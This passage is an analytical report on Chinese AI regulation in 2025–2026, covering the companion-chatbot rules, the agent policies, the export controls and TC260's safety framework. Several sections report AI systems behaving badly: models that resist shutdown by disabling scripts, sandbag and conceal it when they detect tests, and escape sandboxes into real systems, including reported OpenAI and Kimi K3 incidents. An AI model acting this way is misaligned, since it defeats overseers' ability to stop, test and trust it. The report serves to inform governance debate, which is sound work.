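| September 2026 | Four AI products, with names partly hidden ("N**t", "甜*圈" and two others) | AI agents with pornographic material | Warnings, fines, removal or closure if they refused to make corrections |
| September 2026 | Accounts on Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou and WeChat, with names partly hidden | Distorted versions of classic novels | "Dealt with" under the law and platform rules |

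The notice gives no amounts for fines and doesn't identify which of the four products received one. In the earlier cases, officials summoned the operators and ordered changes. That fits the CAC's decision to remove the regulation's own fines from the final Interim Measures. For a small app, closure or removal from an app store can be much worse than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

### Costs to companies

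Apple's AI features for phones show how long a launch in China can take. Apple announced them in 2024 and repeatedly said that the Chinese launch date depended on regulators. It completed the filing on 8 July 2026, and the CAC published it a week later along with those of six other phone services, including Huawei's, Xiaomi's and Samsung's. World Journal's *中國工信部手機端側大模型備案 Apple智能在列* reported that Apple still had to complete a safety assessment and adapt the features before launch. In November Apple extended the filing to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai. The delay can't be attributed entirely to the filing rules, because Apple reportedly also planned to use an Alibaba model in China.

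AI that runs on the device must meet additional requirements. Under the 2025 standard, a phone must check generated content with tools such as keyword lists, keep safety logs and be able to upload or export them. A foreign company has to build these features specifically for the Chinese market.

Sheehan has noted that Chinese developers have faced testing delays too. Large companies can spread the cost of weekly keyword updates, hand-checked samples and monitoring staff over millions of users, which start-ups can't do. A Barron's article in Mint suggests that the rules favour rich incumbents such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Registration reduces the burden for small developers but makes them dependent on a company that has filed a model.

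The industry has still grown quickly. Chinese institutions produced 35 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 in the United States, according to Stanford figures in the same article. The number of people using generative AI in China rose from 602 million at the end of 2025 to more than 700 million in June 2026 (The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026)).

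This growth makes it hard to argue that the rules have crippled Chinese AI, but it doesn't show that they have done little harm, because nobody knows how many products companies abandoned or never started. The Measures exempt research and internal use, so the rules are lightest where Chinese and American companies compete most closely, and the burden falls mainly on consumer products and their release dates.

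### What the counts leave out

The number of filings differs from the number of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes. A company can file several services, and many applications can run on one model. The CAC reports only successful filings. Without figures for rejections, withdrawals and waiting times, it is impossible to tell whether the tests stop weak models or nearly every applicant eventually passes.

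Removal figures are hard to interpret because they can rise when there is more bad content, when officials order a more thorough search, or when companies delete harmless posts to be safe. The totals for 2026 combine pornography, fraud, rumours and other material, so they don't show how much of the effort went into political censorship. The published cases are mostly about fakes, violence and harm to children, the subjects most likely to win public approval. The totals also don't show how much of the material came back after the campaign.

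Inspections of services that have already filed are better evidence. On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security reported on a year of these police checks. More than 60 percent of the companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data, and more than 200 AI services had not implemented China's compulsory cybersecurity grading system, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). At one leading developer, suppliers chose and trained the data labellers, and the developer knew nothing about it. The 2024 and 2025 requirements both make the provider responsible for training and testing these workers. CSET's translators of the 2025 standard had already doubted that regulators could enforce its stricter demands in such a competitive industry.

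The police also found interfaces that let strangers use a model without permission, and models that could leak personal data or passwords. They concluded that most operators were putting their resources into "making the model say fewer wrong things" and had no verifiable control over the model's output or the flow of data. The tests encourage this focus, since most of the questions and the clearest pass marks concern content. ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) reproduces the bureau's text, which describes filing as a procedure for entering the market and not as proof of safety. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the bureau advised companies to extend their work from reviewing content to controlling the whole system.

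The bureau didn't say how many companies the police had inspected or how they were chosen. If the police mainly inspected companies they already suspected, the share of companies with problems in the whole industry could be well below 60 percent.

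## Newer rules on companions, agents and exports, and the unfinished AI law

The police complaint that companies mostly work on "making the model say fewer wrong things" fits the 2023 rules better than later ones. Since autumn 2025, Chinese authorities have adopted or proposed rules on emotional dependence, research ethics, AI agents and the export of powerful models. Most of these rules still address content, but it is no longer the main reason for them.

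| Text | Issued by | Harm named | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | NPC Standing Committee | No specific harm; "risk monitoring and assessment" | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Measures on AI ethics review (trial) | MIIT and nine other bodies | Risks to human dignity, public order, life, health and the environment | In force since spring 2026 |
| Interim measures on human-like AI services | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, State Administration for Market Regulation | Emotional dependence, self-harm, manipulation | In force since 15 July 2026 |
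| Opinions on AI agents | CAC, NDRC, MIIT | Privacy leaks, unauthorised actions, loss of operational control | Policy document since 8 May 2026 |
| Mandatory security standard for agents | TC260, under CAC supervision | Text not yet published | Drafting approved on 1 July 2026 |
| Additions to the export control list | Ministry of Commerce and MOST | Leaks of data important to political security, the economy and social order | Proposed on 16 October 2026 |

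### Companion chatbots

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published a draft regulation on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Chinese officials have fought addiction to games and the internet for years, for example by limiting how long minors may play. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe the draft as the first time these tools have been applied to AI. The 2023 rules on generative AI had a vague clause about addiction, but nobody followed it up.

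The best-known cases of harm were American, and no case in China had received similar publicity. Chinese policy discussions often cited a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the companion app Character.AI. His mother sued the company. The Chinese government also wanted more companion products. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), writing in Sun Yat-sen University's journal, point out that the 2017 AI plan called for assistants capable of emotional interaction and that the AI Plus opinions promoted companion apps.

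As with the generative AI rules, the CAC published the draft alone and other ministries signed the final text, this time four of them. The table of changes draws mainly on *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, an AI safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, and on Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

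| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that imitate people and engage in "emotional interaction" | Only "continuous" emotional interaction; customer service, work, education and research tools excluded |
| A user who mentions suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on users' conversations | Only with each user's separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
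| Minors | Guardian's permission for companion services | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor; guardian's consent for other services under 14 |

Singer and Sheehan had expected the CAC to weaken the consent rule, because almost all Chinese developers train their models on users' conversations. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had objected to the human takeover because a stranger suddenly joining a conversation that a distressed user thought was private could make things worse. The CAC gave way on the duties that would have been hardest for companies, as it had in 2023, and tightened the rules for children.

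Providers must still remind users that they are talking to a machine, show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use and let people leave the conversation easily. They may not flatter users excessively, make them dependent or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. They must send a safety assessment to the CAC's provincial office before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The usual bans on political content also apply.

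Three of the largest apps dropped their companion characters. Maynard reports in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* that Tencent's Yuanbao removed them on 30 June, and that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen chose 15 July, the day the measures took effect. Chinese companies call these characters 智能体, which is also their word for agents that carry out tasks, so a literal translation makes it sound as if they were giving up on AI agents. The measures ban virtual partners only for minors, so the companies went further than required. Checking ages and watching for distress across a huge number of user-made characters may have cost more than the feature was worth.

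It is still unclear when a conversation becomes emotional enough to fall under the rules. TC260 asked for proposals for a technical standard while the CAC was revising the draft. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee, suggested three signs: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its answers, and it writes in a "structured empathetic style". A dialogue with two of the three would be covered, so an ordinary chatbot could count as a companion in some conversations but not others. Dong and Wang think the final definitions still need work. They also criticise the measures for using too simple a standard to identify vulnerable users, and would take mental condition into account.

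California passed a similar law in October 2025, with reminders after three hours instead of two. Users there can sue a company for damages, while in China enforcement depends on the CAC and other agencies.

The companion measures appeared in spring 2026, within a few weeks of the CAC's draft rules on digital virtual humans and MIIT's system of standards for humanoid robots. Han Kun reads them as a layered scheme that covers human-like AI first in conversation, then with a virtual face, and then with a physical body.

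### Ethics review before a project starts

The companion measures cover services for the public, while ethics review applies earlier, when a university or company is still planning its research. The full text of the AI ethics review measures is in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

The head of a project applies to the organisation's ethics committee, describing the algorithms, data, expected uses, risks and emergency plan. At least five members meet, and the committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it. It then checks the project again, usually at least once a year. Organisations without a suitable committee can pay an outside service centre to do the review. One of the six subjects of review, whether people can control the system and intervene in its operation, is the closest the measures come to addressing loss of control.

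Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts, whom a ministry or provincial government organises:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The 2023 ethics measures for science in general already covered these three. The main change is the procedure for AI, with checks at least every six months on projects referred to experts.

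The list would cover a self-driving system or a medical robot. It fits general-purpose models less well, because the third item depends on where the system will be used, and a laboratory may train a model long before anyone decides that. The list does not mention models that can copy themselves or deceive their testers.

Most chatbots could fall under the second item. But under Article 26, a system may not need the outside review if it must already be filed under the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, and the filing includes ethical requirements. The company could then rely on the filing tests, which don't cover loss of control.

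Concordia AI found that the final measures were slightly stricter than the draft of August 2025. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", and MIIT and its partners deleted those words. They also barred a service centre from carrying out both reviews of the same project. But the applicant's own employer still usually carries out the first review, and the measures set no penalties of their own. CAICT and another standards institute plan to write the detailed criteria, and CAICT may also open a review centre.

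### Agents and "loss of operational control"

The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued their opinions on AI agents on 8 May 2026. The opinions define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on their own. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* gives a translation.

The agencies want to sort an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those the agent may make alone. They also want the user to always know what the agent has decided and to have the final word. Geopolitechs asks what this would mean for agents that make payments, delete files or approve loans. The opinions don't assign any of these actions to a category.

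The agencies list "loss of operational control" among the risks that developers should guard against, along with data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities. This is a real change, because the document carries out AI Plus, and neither the AI Plus opinions nor the five-year plan had mentioned loss of control. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributed 行为失控, "behavioural loss of control", to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions.

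This idea is narrower than that of an AI that seeks power over humans, which TC260 had described in its voluntary Framework. An agent that deletes the wrong files because it has too many permissions would count as out of control in the CAC's sense. Such accidents are much more likely, and the remedies are ordinary engineering: limited permissions, logs, attack detection, and tools that stop an agent and undo what it did. These would also make it harder for a more dangerous system to escape.

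The opinions mostly call for research, tools and standards, without deadlines. A Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, overstated the policy by describing it as requiring developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour. The opinions are stricter on sensitive sectors, where the CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide which uses to allow and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies rely mainly on companies' own assessments.

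The opinions give growth at least as much prominence as risk. They are meant to help reach the adoption targets of AI Plus, and they list 19 uses for agents, from scientific research to healthcare. They also encourage the use of agents as tools of government, to guide public opinion and assist courts.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider the worst scenarios exaggerated because those scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. The experts argue that in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, money and access, or switch it off. Their argument depends on those limits working. According to the Reuters report, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test sandbox (an isolated computer environment) at the UK AI Security Institute in August. On 1 September Wang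 Lihong, a senior CAC official, asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems.

### A mandatory standard for agents

The opinions will have more effect if the technical standards behind them are binding. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on agents that describes 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks, misuse of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. According to Concordia AI, the report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about losing control.

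On 1 July the national standards administration approved work on a mandatory standard, General Security Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Agent Application. The state-owned company China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT will lead the drafting, according to *SAC Approves Key Mandatory Standards involving Intelligent and Connected Vehicles, Photovoltaic*, a notice from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. An official Chinese publisher calls it the world's first mandatory national standard for agent security. The drafters are preparing an English version at the same time because China hopes to influence international rules.

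Because the standard will be mandatory, it could keep an unsafe agent off the market, which the May opinions can't do. According to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026), the standard would extend Chinese rules beyond content and training data to systems that can act autonomously. But it will cover only products and services for the public. It would not apply to an agent that a laboratory uses internally to write code or train other models, just as the Interim Measures don't apply to internal models.

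Standards bodies have also published a seven-part guide to how agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools. The authorities intend to make the part on identity codes mandatory after trials, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). TC260's voluntary Framework 3.0, from September 2026, also has an appendix on agents.

### The export control proposal

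Unlike the rules on companions and agents, which deal with harm inside China, the export proposal of October 2026 concerns which technologies may leave the country. Of its 40 technologies, 23 involve AI, according to Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who writes the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

The ministries would ban the export of four kinds of AI technology:

- AI with a high success rate at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself;
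- especially accurate tools for detecting deepfakes in data that crosses China's borders;
- models trained on "core data", which could do particularly serious harm to political security, the economy or social order if it leaked;
- frontier agents for the military, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

The ban would not apply to technology that is already public.

A second group could leave China only with a licence. It includes the weights, source code and design of any frontier model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or ranks in the top ten of a Chinese or international leaderboard for qualities such as intelligence or usage. Moonshot and Alibaba already have models above the parameter threshold, and Colville estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 10²⁶ operations to train. Exporters would also need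 licences for leading agents, systems that find software vulnerabilities, new designs for AI chips and advanced technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors.

The leaderboard condition is unusual because a model's rank depends on its rivals. A fairly small model could need a licence because many people use it. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model on the platform OpenRouter when Colville wrote. Four days after the proposal, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps models run more efficiently and supports V4.1 Flash. Under the proposal, DeepInfer might need a licence too, if the ministries accept OpenRouter as a leaderboard.

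This matters a great deal for open-weight models, because anyone abroad can download weights once a company has published them. The ministries propose "automatic licensing" for open releases. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson described it as 即报即出, meaning roughly that a company can go ahead once it has reported the export. No such procedure exists yet for technology. For imported goods, automatic licences usually take ten working days. Foreign customers would need no licence to use Chinese models through an app or programming interface, or to run light versions on their own devices.

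Colville therefore expects open releases to continue, with the government watching more closely. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter also described the controls in a headline as "not the end of open weight". But the controls would let the ministries delay or block releases later. In April 2025 China disrupted the world's supply of rare earths largely by processing ordinary export licences slowly. Automatic licences are harder to delay, as long as officials keep granting them automatically.

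The ban could matter more than the licence for the most capable models. If a new model were good enough at hacking or copying itself to meet the benchmark, its developer could not publish the weights and would have to remove the dangerous skill or keep the model in China. Kimi K3's escape from the British sandbox suggests that Chinese developers are getting close to the abilities the ministries describe, although one escape doesn't show a high success rate.

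The proposed export ban would cover models that can escape or copy themselves, abilities that safety researchers test for as warning signs of loss of control. It would keep some dangerous models from spreading. But Colville mentions no requirement for companies to test or contain such models inside China, where they could do just as much damage. An export ban protects other countries from the models or denies them a useful weapon.

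The rest of the list looks mainly strategic. Chip designs and large computing clusters aren't dangerous in themselves, and a leaderboard measures quality or popularity. Deepfake detectors make people safer, so a government worried only about safety would want to share them. The United States used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations in its short-lived export controls on model weights in January 2025, but exempted open-weight models.

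The government had already treated agents as a strategic asset that spring. About two weeks before the agent policy came out, the foreign investment review office blocked a foreign takeover of the Chinese agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo it, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The October proposal is best read as protecting China's technological position and letting officials see what is leaving the country. Its ban on hacking and self-copying AI also serves safety, whatever the ministries' reasons for including it.

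### The national AI law

None of these texts replaces a general law on AI. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative work plans for 2023 and 2024 as a bill it was preparing to send to the NPC Standing Committee. In 2025 it no longer named the law and promised only to advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI. The law first entered the plan about half a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the shock of ChatGPT alone can't explain why the State Council removed it.

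Scholars had meanwhile written their own drafts of an AI law. Groups led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law each wrote a comprehensive draft of around 30 pages. On 9 April 2026 a third group, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page "basic law" that leaves most details to later regulations.

The Nanjing scholars would ban some uses of AI, including terrorism, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and class others as high-risk, including its use in courts, hospitals, schools and critical infrastructure. People affected by AI would have rights, and several articles would limit the state's use of it. The lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier proposed four parallel laws: the basic law and separate ones on risk, innovation and the public sector.

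Lawmakers took a smaller step in October 2025, when they added Article 20 to the Cybersecurity Law. Under the article, the state supports research on theory and algorithms, builds data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision" (text in Zou 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*). Zou, a law scholar, thinks the article raises principles from earlier regulations to the level of statute. Every clause of Article 20 describes what the state does, and Concordia AI notes in *AI Safety in China #23* that it belongs to the law's chapter on support and promotion and creates no new duties for developers.

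The best-known argument for a single law is an article in Science by a group that included Zhou, Zhang and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They argue that China should simplify and harmonise its rules, possibly in one law. They approve of the exemptions for research and open-source models, but recommend "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks of misuse. Companies would gain from clearer rules, which may explain why Alibaba and DeepSeek staff co-wrote the article.

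The companion rules show some of the difficulties of regulating AI without a dedicated law. Han Kun noted that the CAC had to base its draft on the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law and several other texts because no AI statute existed. Penalties are also weak. The State Council generally caps the fines that ministries can create in their own rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where people's lives or health suffer, and the companion measures use both maximums. A law could set much larger fines and bind courts, police and other state bodies that a CAC regulation can't easily reach.

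Opponents of a unified AI law say that the technology changes too fast. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" for one and that a systematic law was "not advisable", because it would be too rigid. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, favours "small-incision" legislation that deals with one typical risk at a time, followed by broader laws that consolidate the common questions. The companion measures support this view, since they took effect less than seven months after the first draft, while a bill usually spends six to fourteen months in the legislature alone. Courts can also fill gaps. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published guidance on AI disputes, including those over face swaps and cloned voices.

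Narrow rules suit harms from a particular product, such as a companion app. They work less well for a powerful general model that a company trains and uses internally, because every product rule applies only once the public has access. The Nanjing draft would avoid much of the rigidity that critics fear, but it leaves the detailed rules for such a model to later regulations, so a short basic law might not close this gap for years.

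The government returned to the subject in 2026, when the State Council's annual plan listed legislation on AI in general as well as on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The NDRC promised faster legislation at its briefing on 3 November. The agency's Wang Ruomeng named the same subjects there and said officials would regularly review the rules and update outdated ones. Journalists expected DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to be among the companies affected, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports.

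These promises could lead to a single statute, a short basic law supplemented by other laws, or several separate laws. The NDRC gave no date and published no text. If the State Council sent a bill to the Standing Committee in early 2027 and it went through the usual three reviews, it would be adopted between mid-2027 and spring 2028.

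## Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework compared

China has no general AI law. Its fullest official list of AI dangers is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. The structure changes little, so readers can compare the three versions passage by passage to see what the drafters added.

### Who writes it and what force it has

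The CAC guides the work, and TC260 recruits the specialists who write the text. CNCERT released version 2.0 jointly with TC260, while the cover of version 3.0 names only TC260. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, lists the CAC's research academy and its data and technology centre among the drafters of 3.0. A commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews counts 26 institutes, universities and companies in all. In version 2.0, TC260 thanked Alibaba and Huawei, among others.

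State newspapers overstate the document's rank. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, wrote in Science and Technology Daily that the Chinese government had drafted 2.0, although the Framework is soft law from a standards committee. Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained to state television why companies should follow it anyway. In the interview, reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares the Framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and expects customers to put more trust in companies that follow it.

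In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, the Carnegie Endowment's analysis of version 2.0, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare the Framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

### Three groups of risk

TC260 sorts risks by source and proposes technical remedies for each group. The definitions in the table are from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

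| Group | Source of the danger | Examples in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment | False output, poisoned training data, models that deceive their testers |
| Application | Mistaken, excessive or malicious use | Hijacked agents, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
| Derivative | The wider effects of AI on society, the environment, culture and ethics | Damage to social structures, AI escaping human control |

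Version 1.0 had only the first two groups and listed loss of control last among the application risks, under ethics. In 2.0, TC260 added the derivative group and moved loss of control into it.

By version 3.0, loss-of-control risks appeared in all three groups. The framework classes a model hiding its abilities as an inherent risk, an agent breaking into a computer on its own initiative as an application risk, and AI escaping human control altogether as a derivative risk. Each group has its own chapter of remedies, so a developer looking for everything TC260 recommends against loss of control has to read three chapters. Derivative risks take up about two of the eleven pages that describe risks, and application risks take up about six.

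### Loss of control in 2024, 2025 and 2026

Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) says in one sentence that a future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. TC260 didn't explain what would cause this or when it might happen. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, this was the first time China had explicitly included such a scenario. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, also regarded version 1.0 as the first framework of its kind to give substantial attention to the risks of frontier AI.

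In 2025 TC260 added a first step to the scenario, in which the AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power. This makes the scenario harder to guard against, because regulators who test models at intervals might find no warning signs before the leap.

TC260 also added an appendix on trustworthy AI, which began with human control and recommended that people keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations", the drafters suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let people stop a system immediately. They didn't explain how to make a switch that a much more intelligent system couldn't get around.

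In the 2026 preface, TC260 began to describe part of the danger as current. It wrote that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. AI helps to build better AI, which can then make further improvements faster. TC260 called for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

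Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) cited this warning to argue that the United States and China should slow their race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly. The summary printed with the column says AI "may show" a self-accelerating trend, but the Chinese wording, 已显现出, means that the trend has already appeared. TC260 gave no figures for the speed-up in the preface and left open whether people would lose control.

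### Models that resisted shutdown and hid their abilities

The strongest new evidence in 3.0 is in a box about "unexpected autonomous behaviour". TC260 describes three kinds of case:

- Some models received an order to shut down and kept working, for example by changing or disabling the script that would have stopped them.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, deliberately performed worse and concealed what they had done, in order to get a more favourable result.
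- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and entered real systems outside.

TC260 attributes the cases to industry reports and names no model or laboratory. The last kind of case fits the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents two months earlier. TC260 mentions no tests of its own, so the box shows which reports the drafters believed but adds no independent evidence.

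The explanation of this behaviour has also changed since 2024. In the original scenario, a self-aware AI wants power. In the 2026 list of inherent risks, a model breaks rules, takes permissions and resources without authorisation, or deceives its testers in order to complete a task. This is closer to what researchers have observed, and it doesn't require a machine to be conscious. Engineers can also study it today by testing how a model responds to a shutdown command.

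The drafters wrote that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and the validity of safety tests. Chinese regulation relies heavily on testing, and a model that can tell when it is in a test could give the examiners the answers they want. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR, Li Yangchun of the CAC's research academy describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside checks and spot checks by regulators. More checks help much less against a model that behaves well for every examiner than against a dishonest company.

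### Weapons, open models and the fifth principle

The table follows three other subjects through the versions.

| Subject | 1.0, 2024 | 2.0, 2025 | 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | AI lowers the skill that non-experts need to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Training data contains weapons knowledge, which terrorists may be able to obtain through AI | Separate section on cyberattacks; call to study agreed guidelines for "catastrophic risks" |
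| Open-weight models | Flaws in a foundation model pass to models built on it | Criminals can more easily train "malicious models" | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy; closed models have weaknesses too |
| Preventing loss of control | Not among the four principles | New fifth principle | Fifth principle names agents as a prominent risk |

The 2025 version added an explanation of how AI creates weapons risks. Models are trained on very broad collections of text, some of which covers the theory behind nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Extremists might then obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. Sheehan and Singer call this explanation perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model inevitably involves knowledge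 with both civilian and military uses.

The proposed remedy was to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. This would limit what a model can produce without outside sources, but a model that can search for documents might still find the same information. Developers would also have to control what it retrieves and which questions it answers.

The 2026 version concentrates on cyberattacks. It describes how people can order a complex attack in ordinary language, and how defences based on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt. It also says that an agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack a system that blocks it. A second box reports that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks in research and tests, and have broken through the limits of their test environments.

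The main change on open-weight models came in 2025 with version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer describe it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks. That is right for deliberate misuse, but TC260 had already warned in 2024 that flaws can spread from one model to others built on it. Sheehan and Singer found the remedy in version 2.0 unsatisfying because it only called for better assessment of how flaws spread.

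A year later TC260 identified a more basic problem. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't fix every copy. In the same paragraph TC260 criticises closed models because their makers alone write the safety rules, which outsiders can hardly audit and users can't adjust. Both criticisms are reasonable. The second also suits Chinese companies that compete with closed American models by publishing their weights.

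TC260 also rewrote the fifth principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert interpretation on the CAC's website, which Reuters quoted, the 2025 principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. The first example in the 2026 version is agents whose behaviour gets out of control, which is usually a much smaller danger. The framework still covers the larger danger, because the first principle now lists human survival among the things that require timely action when AI endangers them.

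The rest of the fifth principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. This wording clearly comes from a speech Xi gave in Shanghai that July, two months before the framework was released. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quotes nearly identical words from the speech.

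### Agents and robots

Version 3.0 gives agents and robots their own sections among the application risks. Wen explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that this is because people in the internet era carried practices and information from the real world into cyberspace, whereas an agent's actions in cyberspace now affect the real world.

TC260 divides the risks of agents into four kinds, which correspond roughly to the parts of an agent:

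- Identity and permissions: someone steals an agent's credentials, or the agent has more access than it needs.
- Planning: the agent misunderstands its instructions, or an attacker gives it a different goal.
- Tools: an attacker tampers with a tool or with the data that the tool returns.
- Memory: false information in the agent's stored memory leads to bad decisions later, or an attacker steals the memory.

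The section on robots, or "embodied AI", covers machines in factories, hospitals, homes and traffic. It lists the risks that a sudden change of light may confuse a robot's sensors and that a model's false output may make a robot injure someone. It also lists emotional dependence on care robots and failures that spread from one machine to the rest of a fleet. The companion chatbot rules had dealt with emotional dependence two months earlier, but only for online services.

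The appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. According to OhmyNews, the appendix recommends that organisations give each agent a unique identity and only the access it needs, and require human approval for high-risk operations. It also recommends that, when retiring an agent, they withdraw its credentials and stop any processes still running.

Stopping leftover processes also helps against a more capable agent that tries to keep itself running, so the appendix can reduce some loss-of-control risks even where it was meant to address careless administration. But this depends on the organisation knowing about all its agents, and an agent that had secretly copied itself to another computer would not be in the records.

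### How the grading works

In 2025, TC260 introduced a scheme for grading AI systems by their level of intelligence, how people use them and the scale of use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the grading principles and a finer classification of risks as the two main changes in that version. The 2026 version has five grades, and ministries responsible for particular sectors are supposed to write their own detailed rules. A hospital regulator could then set stricter conditions for a diagnostic system than for an appointment chatbot.

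Like the expert ethics review, this grading system suits a finished product better than a new frontier model, which has no users or settled use before release. Only the model's intelligence would suggest a high grade, so its grade depends on how much weight regulators give that factor. Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 system fairly general and somewhat bureaucratic.

### What else is on the list

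The Framework covers both extreme dangers and much more familiar concerns of the party-state. According to OhmyNews, the familiar concerns in version 3.0 include illegal information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare", information cocoons, the loss of cultural diversity, unequal access to AI and limits on carbon emissions. The appendix on trustworthy AI also includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

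The framework lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent risks, next to defects in chips and software. TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and unilateral restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. The complaint was already in the 2024 version. It concerns the behaviour of governments, so it fits poorly in a category for flaws inherent in AI. China proposed export controls of its own a month after version 3.0 came out.

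The framework has given more space to social harms over time. The 2024 version mentions vaguely that AI is changing traditional views on employment, childbearing and education. The 2025 version says that AI reduces the value of labour and causes "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". It also warns that people who rely on AI could lose the ability to learn, do research and create independently.

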